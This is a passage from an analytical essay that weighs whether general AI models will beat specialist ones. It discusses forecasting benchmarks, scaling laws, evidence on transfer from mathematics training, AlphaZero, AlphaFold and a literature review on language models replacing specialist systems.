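The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's condition about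 teams.

| Test in 2026 | Result for AI | Geopolitical questions? | Human team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bots against Pros, summer | 0.26 points behind, not significant | Some | Yes, ten Pros |
| Metaculus Cup, summer | First, second and fifth | Some | No, separate entrants |
| ForecastBench, July | Statistically level | Some | No, median of separate forecasts |

None of these results shows AI meaningfully outperforming a trained human team at geopolitical forecasting. Metaculus (2026) covers science, technology, health and AI as well as geopolitics, so the overall scores don't isolate performance on geopolitical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has not been refuted so far.

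It has not been tested very hard, though. AI systems should catch up with human forecasters and then level off if those forecasters are near the limit, or keep improving if they are not. Both views predict roughly what happened in 2026, so only results from later seasons can distinguish them.

There is some indirect evidence about how accurate forecasts can get. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and co-authors, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, found that prediction markets had only 3–6% less error than simple statistical models on sports results and film revenues. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately keep contests even. The markets in that study beat a forecaster who always says 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pros beat the same forecaster by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so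 the Pros still have about 0.12 of error, and nobody knows how much of it is avoidable.

The best human teams also seem to do better than ordinary professional superforecasters. On Astral Codex Ten's rough scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 100, professionals score about 35 and the best teams 40–50. Two of its guesses at where AI might level off are 56 and 65. These numbers are partly guesswork, but if some people regularly beat the professionals, the professionals are below the limit of what is possible. Astral Codex Ten gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top humans.

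Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, gives more reason for scepticism. ForecastBench includes the current market price with questions taken from prediction markets, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat that price. Market prices may be close to the limit of possible accuracy, or most systems may have learned little beyond the price they saw.

Forecasting also involves different kinds of tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still expect top superforecasters to be better than AI at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers often need answers to this kind of question.

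*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for either prediction as written. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied to the new results. Their list of main essays, *At a glance*, includes several from the summer of 2026, but none with a title about either test.

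### Is there a scale to be ahead on?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised a more basic objection in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody would rank squirrels above people in intelligence.

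A machine can exceed people in intelligence even if, as Kelly rightly says, there is no obvious single scale for it. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, any scoring system that gives more points for better performances will rank that athlete higher. Likewise, a machine that did better than the best people on every dimension of intelligence would be superhuman under any reasonable weighting, even if the dimensions had nothing in common.

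His objection does matter when the results are mixed. Suppose the best people score 100 on each of three abilities and a machine scores 150, 150 and 90. With equal weights, the machine averages 130. If the third ability gets 90% of the weight and the others 5% each, the machine averages 96, which is below the human score. Facts about intelligence alone don't determine the right weights, so reporting the three results separately is more informative.

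Kelly also argued that engineering involves trade-offs, and that a mind built to do everything would do each thing less well than a specialised one. This version of the specialist claim needs its own evidence, because the number of dimensions does not show how much improving on one reduces performance on another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a single scale, but they mainly argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. People who can always use the machine's answer can at least match it, but they can do worse if they overrule it when it is right. Even when they do equally well, they may be contributing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves.

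## The case for one general learner trained at scale

Many AI developers have bet against the trade-off that Kelly described. They think one model with enough data and computing power will beat specialists in their own fields, and they often cite the successes of "brute force". Search and training both count as brute force, but their successes support different conclusions.

### Search and training

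A program that learns does most of its computing in advance and stores the results in its parameters, whereas one that searches computes when it is given a problem.

Deep Blue relied on search to beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 at chess in May 1997. According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, its 32 processors evaluated 200 million positions per second. IBM credits "brute force computing power", but human knowledge also helped. After Kasparov won their first match 4–2 in 1996, the team improved the formula that evaluated positions and hired more grandmasters as advisers.

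AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its own way of evaluating positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*. Training repeats three steps:

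1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, mostly along moves that the network considers promising, and the search produces improved move probabilities, **π**.
2. When the game ends, the program records the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**, plus a small penalty for large weights.

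If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced. The network learns to reach conclusions immediately that previously required a search, which makes the next search more selective.

| Program | Positions per second | Source of its chess knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | Programmers and grandmasters |
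| Stockfish, 2018 match | About 60 million | Programmers and strong players |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | About 60,000 | Games against itself |

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that their system won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. According to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much time. With that advantage, Stockfish could examine about 30,000 positions for every one AlphaZero examined.

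But AlphaZero's network does far more arithmetic per position than a handcrafted formula, and it ran on four specialised chips that Stockfish did not have. Training for chess took about nine hours. If the self-play games occupied 5,000 chips throughout, as in the 2017 description, they used 45,000 chip-hours, whereas four chips running for three hours of play use 12. Learning still required heavy computing, but most of that computing happened during training instead of during the game.

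AlphaZero still relied on search. Hassabis told VentureBeat that it looks at tens of thousands of positions per decision, while a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100. But even an enormous search can miss what a trained network can recognise. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Lc0, a program similar to AlphaZero, built a fortress in a lost position and drew against Stockfish, which searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as easily winning. This is one game, chosen by the people who trained Lc0's network.

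### A general method can produce specialists

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for all three games, with almost identical settings, but they trained a separate copy for each, so the chess copy had never learned Go. DeepMind described AlphaZero as "a single system", which is true of the method. By the definitions used here, AlphaZero is one general method that produced three specialist models.

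In *The Bitter Lesson*, the essay that people cite most often in favour of scale, Sutton (2019) argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first but later holds it back. As computing gets cheaper, a method that relies on search or learning overtakes that system.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, speech researchers who had built in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost a competition to researchers using statistical models. Every winning system in these examples was specialised for one task. The essay is therefore good evidence against XCON's hand-written rules, but it does not settle whether one model should do everything.

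AlphaZero also supports the narrower lesson. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, relied on the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero dropped this technique, because it does not work in chess, and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Giving up this knowledge about Go evidently did little harm. The experiment did not test giving up specialisation in Go, which would have required one network to learn all three games.

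### Why one model might beat many

The case for a general model needs further premises:

1. Different tasks share structure. Writing a contract and debugging a program both require reading carefully and keeping track of conditions.
2. A model trained on many tasks can learn the shared part once, using data from all of them.
3. Training on one task therefore tends to improve performance on others, which is positive transfer.
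4. An improvement to the shared model then serves every task, while the owner of a hundred separate models would have to make it a hundred times.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a practical version of this argument in remarks reported by R&D World. He said that better pre-training makes every later step easier, because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes as it learns. He also said that OpenAI had pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because it used a different technology and keeping up two separate lines of development is very hard when computing power is limited.

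How much sharing saves depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each requires some shared skills and some skills of its own:

| Cost of the shared skills | Cost of each task's own skills | 100 separate models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,100 | 1,001 |

In the first case, one model costs a tenth as much. In the second, it saves only 9%.

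A developer could also train a base model on the shared skills, make 100 copies and specialise each one, which would cost the same as the single model in both cases. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support only a shared start to training, which most modern specialist models already have. The case for a single finished model also has to show that specialised training in one field continues to help in others.

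### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Transfer has a simple mathematical description. The gradient is the list of the derivatives ∂*L*/∂*w* for all the weights. If *g*_A is the gradient for task A and *g*_B the gradient for task B, a training step of size *η* taken for A changes the loss on B by approximately

−*η* (*g*_A · *g*_B)

Suppose a model has two weights and *g*_A is (3, 1). If *g*_B is (2, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so training on A lowers the loss on B. If *g*_B is (−1, 2), the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so training on A raises the loss on B slightly. Nobody can tell from the names of two subjects which case applies, so researchers have to measure it.

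Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one base model with 14 billion parameters, using only mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and others learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The table shows scores in per cent, including those of the copy that imitated long reasoning.

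| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
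| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Imitation improved mathematics scores almost as much but damaged many other abilities. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal representations more, which may be why the model lost more of its other abilities.

Some of the apparent transfer may only be better formatting. Planning scores rose by more than 50 points under both methods, which would be odd if the base model had been trying and failing to plan. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, the base model scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it did not present its answers in the expected form. Training on a different kind of mathematical task raised the score to 65%. The real transfer was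 positive but modest. On a test where the base model already formatted its answers correctly, reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, and imitation did not raise it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found less consistent results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used Huan's mathematics problems to train the same base model and Gemma, a Google model. After this training, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved the first model's performance in programming, but not in every area.

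Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model uses most often. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers the model gave before training with 16 it gave afterwards. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy not found among the earlier ones.

In their simplified theory, training removes some strategies and leaves the model's relative preferences among the rest unchanged, so the same training can help with one task and hurt another. Suppose that a model facing a new task picks strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that training in mathematics keeps only X and Y. The chance of picking Y rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%, which helps if the task requires Y, but the chance of picking Z falls to zero, so the model fails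 if the task requires Z.

It isn't clear that mathematics is an especially good subject to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on six kinds of problem and found that mathematics was among the least transferable. Training on tables improved performance on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found mathematics the most helpful of four subjects. It compared guaranteed minimum scores rather than measured ones, and used a different set of subjects, so the two results may both be right. Training on one subject improved results on another in nine of its twelve pairings, but training on SQL, a language for querying databases, made results in mathematics slightly worse.

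Transfer can also depend on the kind of feedback. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training a model on open-ended chat, scored by a second model, improved its mathematics and programming almost as much as training it on mathematics did. But when the only feedback came from an automatic answer-checker, the model's open-ended chat soon stopped improving, whatever prompts it was trained on.

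The most favourable result for a general learner comes from Yang and colleagues. A model trained on a mixture of all six subjects beat every single-subject model on every subject. However, each single-subject model was trained on only 1,000 problems. If the mixture drew on all six sets, a fairer comparison would be with a specialist trained on as many problems in its own subject as the mixture contained.

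All these experiments started from fairly small models that already had broad training, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters where the sizes are known. They show that positive transfer still occurs after broad training and is fairly common, but is too irregular to assume.

### What ten times more parameters buys

The other part of the case is that general models improve predictably with scale. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his co-authors at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

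*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

- *L* is the average loss per token, the −ln *p* described earlier.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Text is partly unpredictable, since a sentence can continue in many ways.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a finite model.
- *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from having finite data.
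- *A* and *B* set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink.

The published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted the law again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The corrected law is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

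A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a size penalty of 482.01/3,006, or 0.160, and a data penalty of 0.153, so its loss is 2.131. With ten times as many parameters and the same data, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, about 2.2, to 0.072. The loss falls by about 4%, to 2.042, and the probability the model typically gives the correct token rises from 11.9% to 13.0%.

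Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so this model also costs ten times as much to train. The same money would be better spent on both parameters and data:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1× | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 10× | 2.042 |
| 32 billion | 632 billion | 10× | 2.025 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 100× | 1.955 |

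The models used to fit the law had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, so the last three rows are extrapolations. A drop of a few hundredths in the loss can matter because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unpredictable. Learning long division, for example, improves a model's predictions on only a tiny fraction of them. For the same reason, the law cannot be used to predict which skills will come with a lower loss.

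The correction changed the advice on how much training data to use more than the estimated benefit of a larger model. With the original figures, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters also lowers the loss by 0.089. But those figures implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The lower ratio agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with how his team trained Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its popular name. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original work's advice was robust to various disturbances.

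The individual numbers are less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues give *B* a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value, although *E* and the exponents are much more precise. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the usual procedure tries a grid of starting points, 4,500 by its figures, and that nobody had a principled reason for choosing that grid.

Since 2022, developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning after the initial training, and researchers have proposed separate laws for how scores improve with it. Under one law, scores rise by the same number of points each time compute doubles, while under another they follow an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. If a score rises from 60 to 70 when compute triples, the first law predicts 80 after another tripling, while an S-curve with a ceiling of 80 might predict 76. Cheng and colleagues found the two almost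 indistinguishable over the range they fitted. When they continued training to nearly twice that compute, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the first law, but the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics.

None of these laws compares a general model with a specialist. Hoffmann's law describes training on one mixture of text. A model trained only on legal documents would have its own curve, possibly with a lower loss on them for the same compute. The laws show that a general learner keeps improving with scale, but a specialist may also improve with scale.

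### The critics of scale

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who prefers modular systems, has long argued that scaling will not solve the main problems of language models. In an October 2025 keynote quoted by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." His evidence included Meta's Llama 4, which he thought had fallen below the trend, and GPT-5, which he called "just okay".

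Marcus is right that the scaling laws are only fitted curves, but later results count against his evidence that progress was fading. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That pace is close to the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. But the index reflects everything developers do to improve a model, including reinforcement learning and better use of test-time compute, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from making models larger. Marcus could still be right that larger language models alone would not have been enough.

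The scaling law implies diminishing returns. To halve both penalties under the corrected fit, developers need 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, or about 49 times the compute. Halving them again takes another 49-fold increase in compute. Progress can stay steady only while spending or efficiency grows exponentially, and spending has done so recently. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of this will serve customers rather than train models, and growth of 77% a year cannot last long. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and compute, but results from 2026 cannot test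 that forecast.

Training data could run out before funding does. If the supply were fixed at 200 billion tokens, the loss in the example could never fall below 1.970, however large the model. Real supplies are far larger, but the same reasoning applies.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, which is in limited supply. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". His 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, did not discuss language models, and in the interview he was applying its argument to a new case, although R&D World writes that he "reversed course" on them.

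Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning on mathematics already works somewhat like this. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training produced about 1.6 million attempts from 48,000 problems, over 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. The model generates its own data, as AlphaZero did, so the supply of human text matters less. Sutton was not persuaded, because he thinks mathematics resembles planning within known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned by acting. He also objects that a language model does not change when something unexpected happens to it. Patel pointed out that models can notice a mistake and change their approach while working on a problem, but this leaves their parameters unchanged, so what they learn does not last beyond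 the text they are working with.

Chollet's objection that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data still holds even if scaling continues to work. Systems became far better at the latest version of his puzzles during 2026, as ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), but higher scores do not show that they learn new tasks more efficiently. Skill gained this way may be good enough for someone who only wants the work done, provided that the tasks are known in advance and data for them exist. For tasks that are unforeseen or lack data, the case for a general learner depends on transfer from other tasks.

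## The case for specialist models

Transfer can also be negative, which is one reason why Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to win. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every system has limited parameters, data and computing power.
2. Learning extra tasks uses up some of these resources and can make a model worse at the tasks it already does.
3. So, with the same resources, a system that concentrates on one task will usually do it better than a system that covers many.
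4. People abandon systems that cost too much or do badly at the tasks that matter, much as natural selection removes organisms that fit their surroundings poorly.
5. So the most successful systems will be specialists, or combinations of them.

Premise 1 is obviously true, but whether it favours specialists depends on how many fields the developer wants to cover. Suppose she has 100 units of training compute. If she only wants to predict protein structures, she can use all 100 on proteins, whereas a general learner covering ten fields might use ten on them. If she wants all ten fields, each specialist also gets ten units, and the general learner may gain from what the fields have in common. Limited resources are therefore a good reason to build a specialist for one job, but they don't by themselves favour ten specialists over one general system.

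Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, try to express the trade-off as a formula. They conjecture that for a fixed computing budget *B*,

*R* · *C* ≤ *f*(*B*)

where *R* is a system's reliability within its domains, *C* is how many domains it covers, and *f* is some function that increases with the budget. They acknowledge that nobody has proved this. Even if it is true, reliability cannot exceed 100%, so the formula stops limiting a system once *f*(*B*) reaches *C*. If *f* grows without limit, a large enough budget allows full reliability across any finite range of domains.

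Their example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that analyses how beams bend. They report a perplexity of 1.08, meaning it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 93%. That figure does not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model. Its training data also came from physics simulations, so an even narrower program could already do the calculations.

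Premise 4 is true but incomplete, because selection can also reward breadth. Rats and crows thrive because they can live almost anywhere, and many customers would rather have one good assistant than fifty excellent ones. Goldfeder and colleagues write that large language models have become dominant among general systems, and they attribute this to momentum created by shared tools and benchmarks. They may be right, but then they are treating success as a sign of fitness only when specialists succeed.

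### When two tasks pull against each other

Premise 2 depends on how often the gradients of different tasks conflict. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)² on task A and (*w* − 1)² on task B.

| Value of *w* | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Effect on B of a small training step for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −2 | Helps |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | Harms |

At *w* = 0, increasing the weight reduces both losses. At *w* = 2, a step of size 0.1 for task A moves the weight to 2.2, which lowers the loss on A from 1 to 0.64 but raises the loss on B from 1 to 1.44. If the program gives both tasks equal importance, the two gradients cancel at *w* = 2 and training stops there, with a loss of 1 on each task. The same pair of tasks can therefore help each other early in training and conflict later. Two specialists with one weight each would both reach a loss of zero.

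If the general model has a second weight, *u*, which it adds to *w* only on task B, then both losses are zero when *w* = 3 and *u* = −2. This model has two weights, the same number as the two specialists together. The conflict arose because the first model had too little capacity and could not treat the two tasks differently. A larger general model need not have either problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. They cite a 2017 overview of multi-task learning as evidence that other tasks can interfere with each other, but it predates today's large language models. The later experiments with mathematics training found both benefits and interference, so premise 2 is true of some combinations of tasks but not in general.

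### Structure that a network does not have to learn

Specialists can have another advantage, because their designers can build facts about the task into the network. The total price of a shopping basket, for example, does not depend on the order in which someone lists the items. A network can guarantee this by processing each item separately, adding up the results and only then processing the sum:

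*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *ρ*(*φ*(*x*₁) + … + *φ*(*x*ₙ))

Here *φ* and *ρ* are smaller networks. If *φ* simply squared its input, the sum for the items 2, 3 and 5 would be 4 + 9 + 25 = 38 in any order. Whatever *φ* and *ρ* learn during training, the order cannot affect the answer. A network that reads the items as an ordered list has to learn from examples that order doesn't matter, and ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders.

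Designers can handle rotation in a similar way. Rotating a molecule doesn't change the distances between its atoms, so a network that receives only these distances must give the same answer for every orientation. Such choices can also remove important information. A molecule and its mirror image have the same distances, so the network must give the same answer for both, although they may behave very differently in the body.

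Standard language models are not guaranteed to ignore the order of their input. Rezaee explains in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) that they encode each token's position and let each token draw only on earlier ones, and that both features make order matter. Egressy and Stühmer, whose work Rezaee reviews, had to replace both features before they could prove that a language model treated its input as a set. Another team matched a transformer's performance with roughly a tenth of the parameters by building in indifference to order. This made the network smaller, but it does not show that the larger network was unable to learn the same thing.

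### AlphaFold, with more and less built in

Goldfeder and colleagues chose AlphaFold as their main example because it made dramatic gains with a design and training aimed at one scientific task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from its sequence of amino acids.

DeepMind built several facts about proteins into AlphaFold 2, which it published in 2021. The network compared a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, because positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded shape. It refined its estimates for pairs of amino acids in groups of three, since the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third limit the distance from the first to the third. Rotating the whole protein made no difference to its final stage. Building in these facts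 helped because the network did not have to learn them all from experimental structures, which are slow and expensive to obtain.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) improved on AlphaFold 2 even though it has less structure built into its design. It starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into position. It has no built-in treatment of rotation, so its developers trained it on randomly rotated copies of molecular structures. It relies less on data from evolutionarily related proteins, and it also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

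This supports half of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for reconciling specialisation with Sutton's Bitter Lesson, since built-in knowledge of proteins became less important. The other half is that working only on proteins remains an advantage. Supporting that would require a comparison with a general model on the same proteins, which they do not provide. Rezaee's two references on protein structure are about models trained on proteins, so they also do not show whether a general model rivals AlphaFold in 2026.

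Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI asked to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" would match a protein specialist, unless it developed specialised parts internally. That exception makes their claim hard to refute. If a general model matched AlphaFold, they could say that it contained a protein specialist. They might be right, but a developer deciding what to build would still have learned that one general model was enough.

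### What language models have and have not replaced

Rezaee looked for evidence across many more fields, reviewing 186 papers from 2016 to 2026 on nine types of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, molecules, computer code, databases of linked facts, 3D point clouds and protein structures. The review contains no convincing case of language models generally replacing specialist models for any of these types.

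Rezaee counts a language model as a replacement only if it does the relevant computation itself, on text. This excludes systems in which a separate network processes an image first, or in which the language model writes a program that does the work. The test is a reasonable way to find out what language alone can do, but it is stricter than the specialist claim requires. A general learner with its own image network is still a general learner, and someone who wants an image analysed has no reason to care which part of the system analysed it.

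Language models do compete in some situations:

- When a table has only a handful of labelled examples, a language model can use what it already knows about the subject. A system called TabLLM turns each row into a sentence to make this possible. As labelled examples accumulate, programs based on decision trees overtake such systems at a much lower cost.
- On artificial mazes and maps, models that received the layout as text did better than vision-language models that received it as an image. This suggests that language works well once someone has turned a spatial problem into symbols. It was not a comparison with a specialist.
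- SimKGC, which uses a language model to fill in missing entries in databases of linked facts, beat methods based on the pattern of links. But it could read written descriptions that the other methods did not receive.
- MoLFormer, trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, reportedly beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tests.

MoLFormer is the most impressive of these. It uses a language-style network, but it is a specialist model because its developers trained it on molecules. Its success, like AlphaFold 3's, shows that enough data from one field can make up for missing structure, but not that a model trained on everything can do the same.

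Rezaee also found a recurring pattern in the opposite direction, in which researchers on proteins, tables and molecules tried representations based on text or sequences, found them insufficient, and added structural information back. SaProt, a protein model, received extra symbols describing the local 3D shape, while some chemistry systems regained access to graph-based tools. Rezaee concludes that specialisation had moved to another part of the system. However, someone looking for examples of structure coming back will miss the projects that never needed it. AlphaFold 3 is a prominent counterexample, since its designers took structure out.

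### Removing the language model

The clearest experiment in the review concerns forecasting from time series, such as hourly electricity use. Tan and co-authors took three forecasting systems built around pretrained language models and removed or replaced the language model in each. They compared the versions on thirteen datasets, using two measures of error. The versions without a language model did better in most comparisons, although they had far fewer parameters and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run.

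Two further tests help explain this. When the researchers replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and retrained the systems, they did as well or better, so knowledge gained from text was not helping. When the researchers shuffled the order of the input, the predictions hardly changed, even though a time series is defined by its order.

This is strong evidence that the language model contributed nothing useful to these three systems, but it does not show how well a current general model would forecast if it received the data with a description of what they measure and could write its own forecasting code. The shuffling result may also be due as much to the datasets as to the models, because a system that ignores time should score poorly on a good test of forecasting.

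Fatemi and co-authors tested language models on graphs, which consist of points and the connections between them. The same graph can be written as text in many ways, such as a list of numbered pairs or a story about who is friends with whom. Changing only how the graph was described changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A program designed for graphs would not have this problem, because it would receive the connections directly.

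If each version of the text lists every connection, they all contain the same information, so the swings must come from what the model can do with that information rather than from what the text preserves, which is Rezaee's explanation. In a companion study, the same group trained a small network to pass the graph to the language model in a learned form instead of words, which raised accuracy by up to 73 points. The language model could evidently answer many of the questions once it received the graph in a suitable form.

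### How far to trust the review

Rezaee screened the papers alone and reports that a test against a second rater showed only moderate agreement (*κ* = 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Rezaee estimates that the screening rule wrongly discards about 6% of eligible papers. A separate check showed that the database search would have missed about one in seven papers already known to be relevant, though Rezaee found such papers by following citations.

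The quality of the studies is a bigger worry. Rezaee rated 43 of them on six possible sources of bias, and 142 of the 258 ratings were "unclear". In 86% of the studies, it was impossible to tell whether the competing systems had similar computing budgets, and 88% did not address whether the test data had leaked into a model's training. These gaps weaken claims that specialist models perform better, and also claims that language models do.

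Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, shows how hard such results are to interpret. It reportedly beat specialist methods by 5 to 15 points. Later researchers found that some test data had leaked into its training, and that the same base model, given ordinary instruction training but no training on tables, reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. These findings weaken the claim that Tabula-8B had learned to analyse tables, but they also mean that training on tables added very little to the general model.

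The review is also partly out of date, since only 29 of its 186 references date from 2026. General models have improved quickly since the earlier studies, so the size of a gap in 2023 or 2024 is a poor guide to its size now. Rezaee's negative conclusion is best read as "not shown", which is also how Rezaee puts it for most of the nine types of data.

### A broad learner that is not a language model

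TabPFN complicates both sides' arguments. It is a transformer that predicts missing entries in tables, and it was not trained on any text. Its developers generated a huge number of artificial datasets from random rules, hid some of the answers and trained the network to fill them in. When given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together, it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

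According to Rezaee, TabPFN outperforms boosted decision trees on small datasets and matches the performance of carefully tuned automatic systems while being about 230 times faster. With some data preparation, the same approach also works for time series, and it competes with well-tuned graph networks.

Whether this result supports the case for specialists depends on what TabPFN is compared with. It is more specialised than a language model, since it handles only numbers arranged in tables, but more general than a program trained from scratch on one hospital's records, which it often outperforms because it has been trained on many other problems. Its main strength comes from its training data rather than from a design suited to one type of problem, as advocates of general learning would predict. But its developers chose that data specifically for tables, and training on a large part of the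 internet evidently did not work as well.

A comparison across 142 datasets found that models of this type did best on small and medium-sized tables whose new rows resembled the old ones. When conditions changed over time or between groups, decision trees and other networks often did as well or better.

### The comparison that is missing

Much of this dispute would be easier to settle if researchers had scaled up both kinds of model together. The quantity they need is the gap

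*Δ*(*N*) = *L*_general(*N*) − *L*_specialist(*N*)

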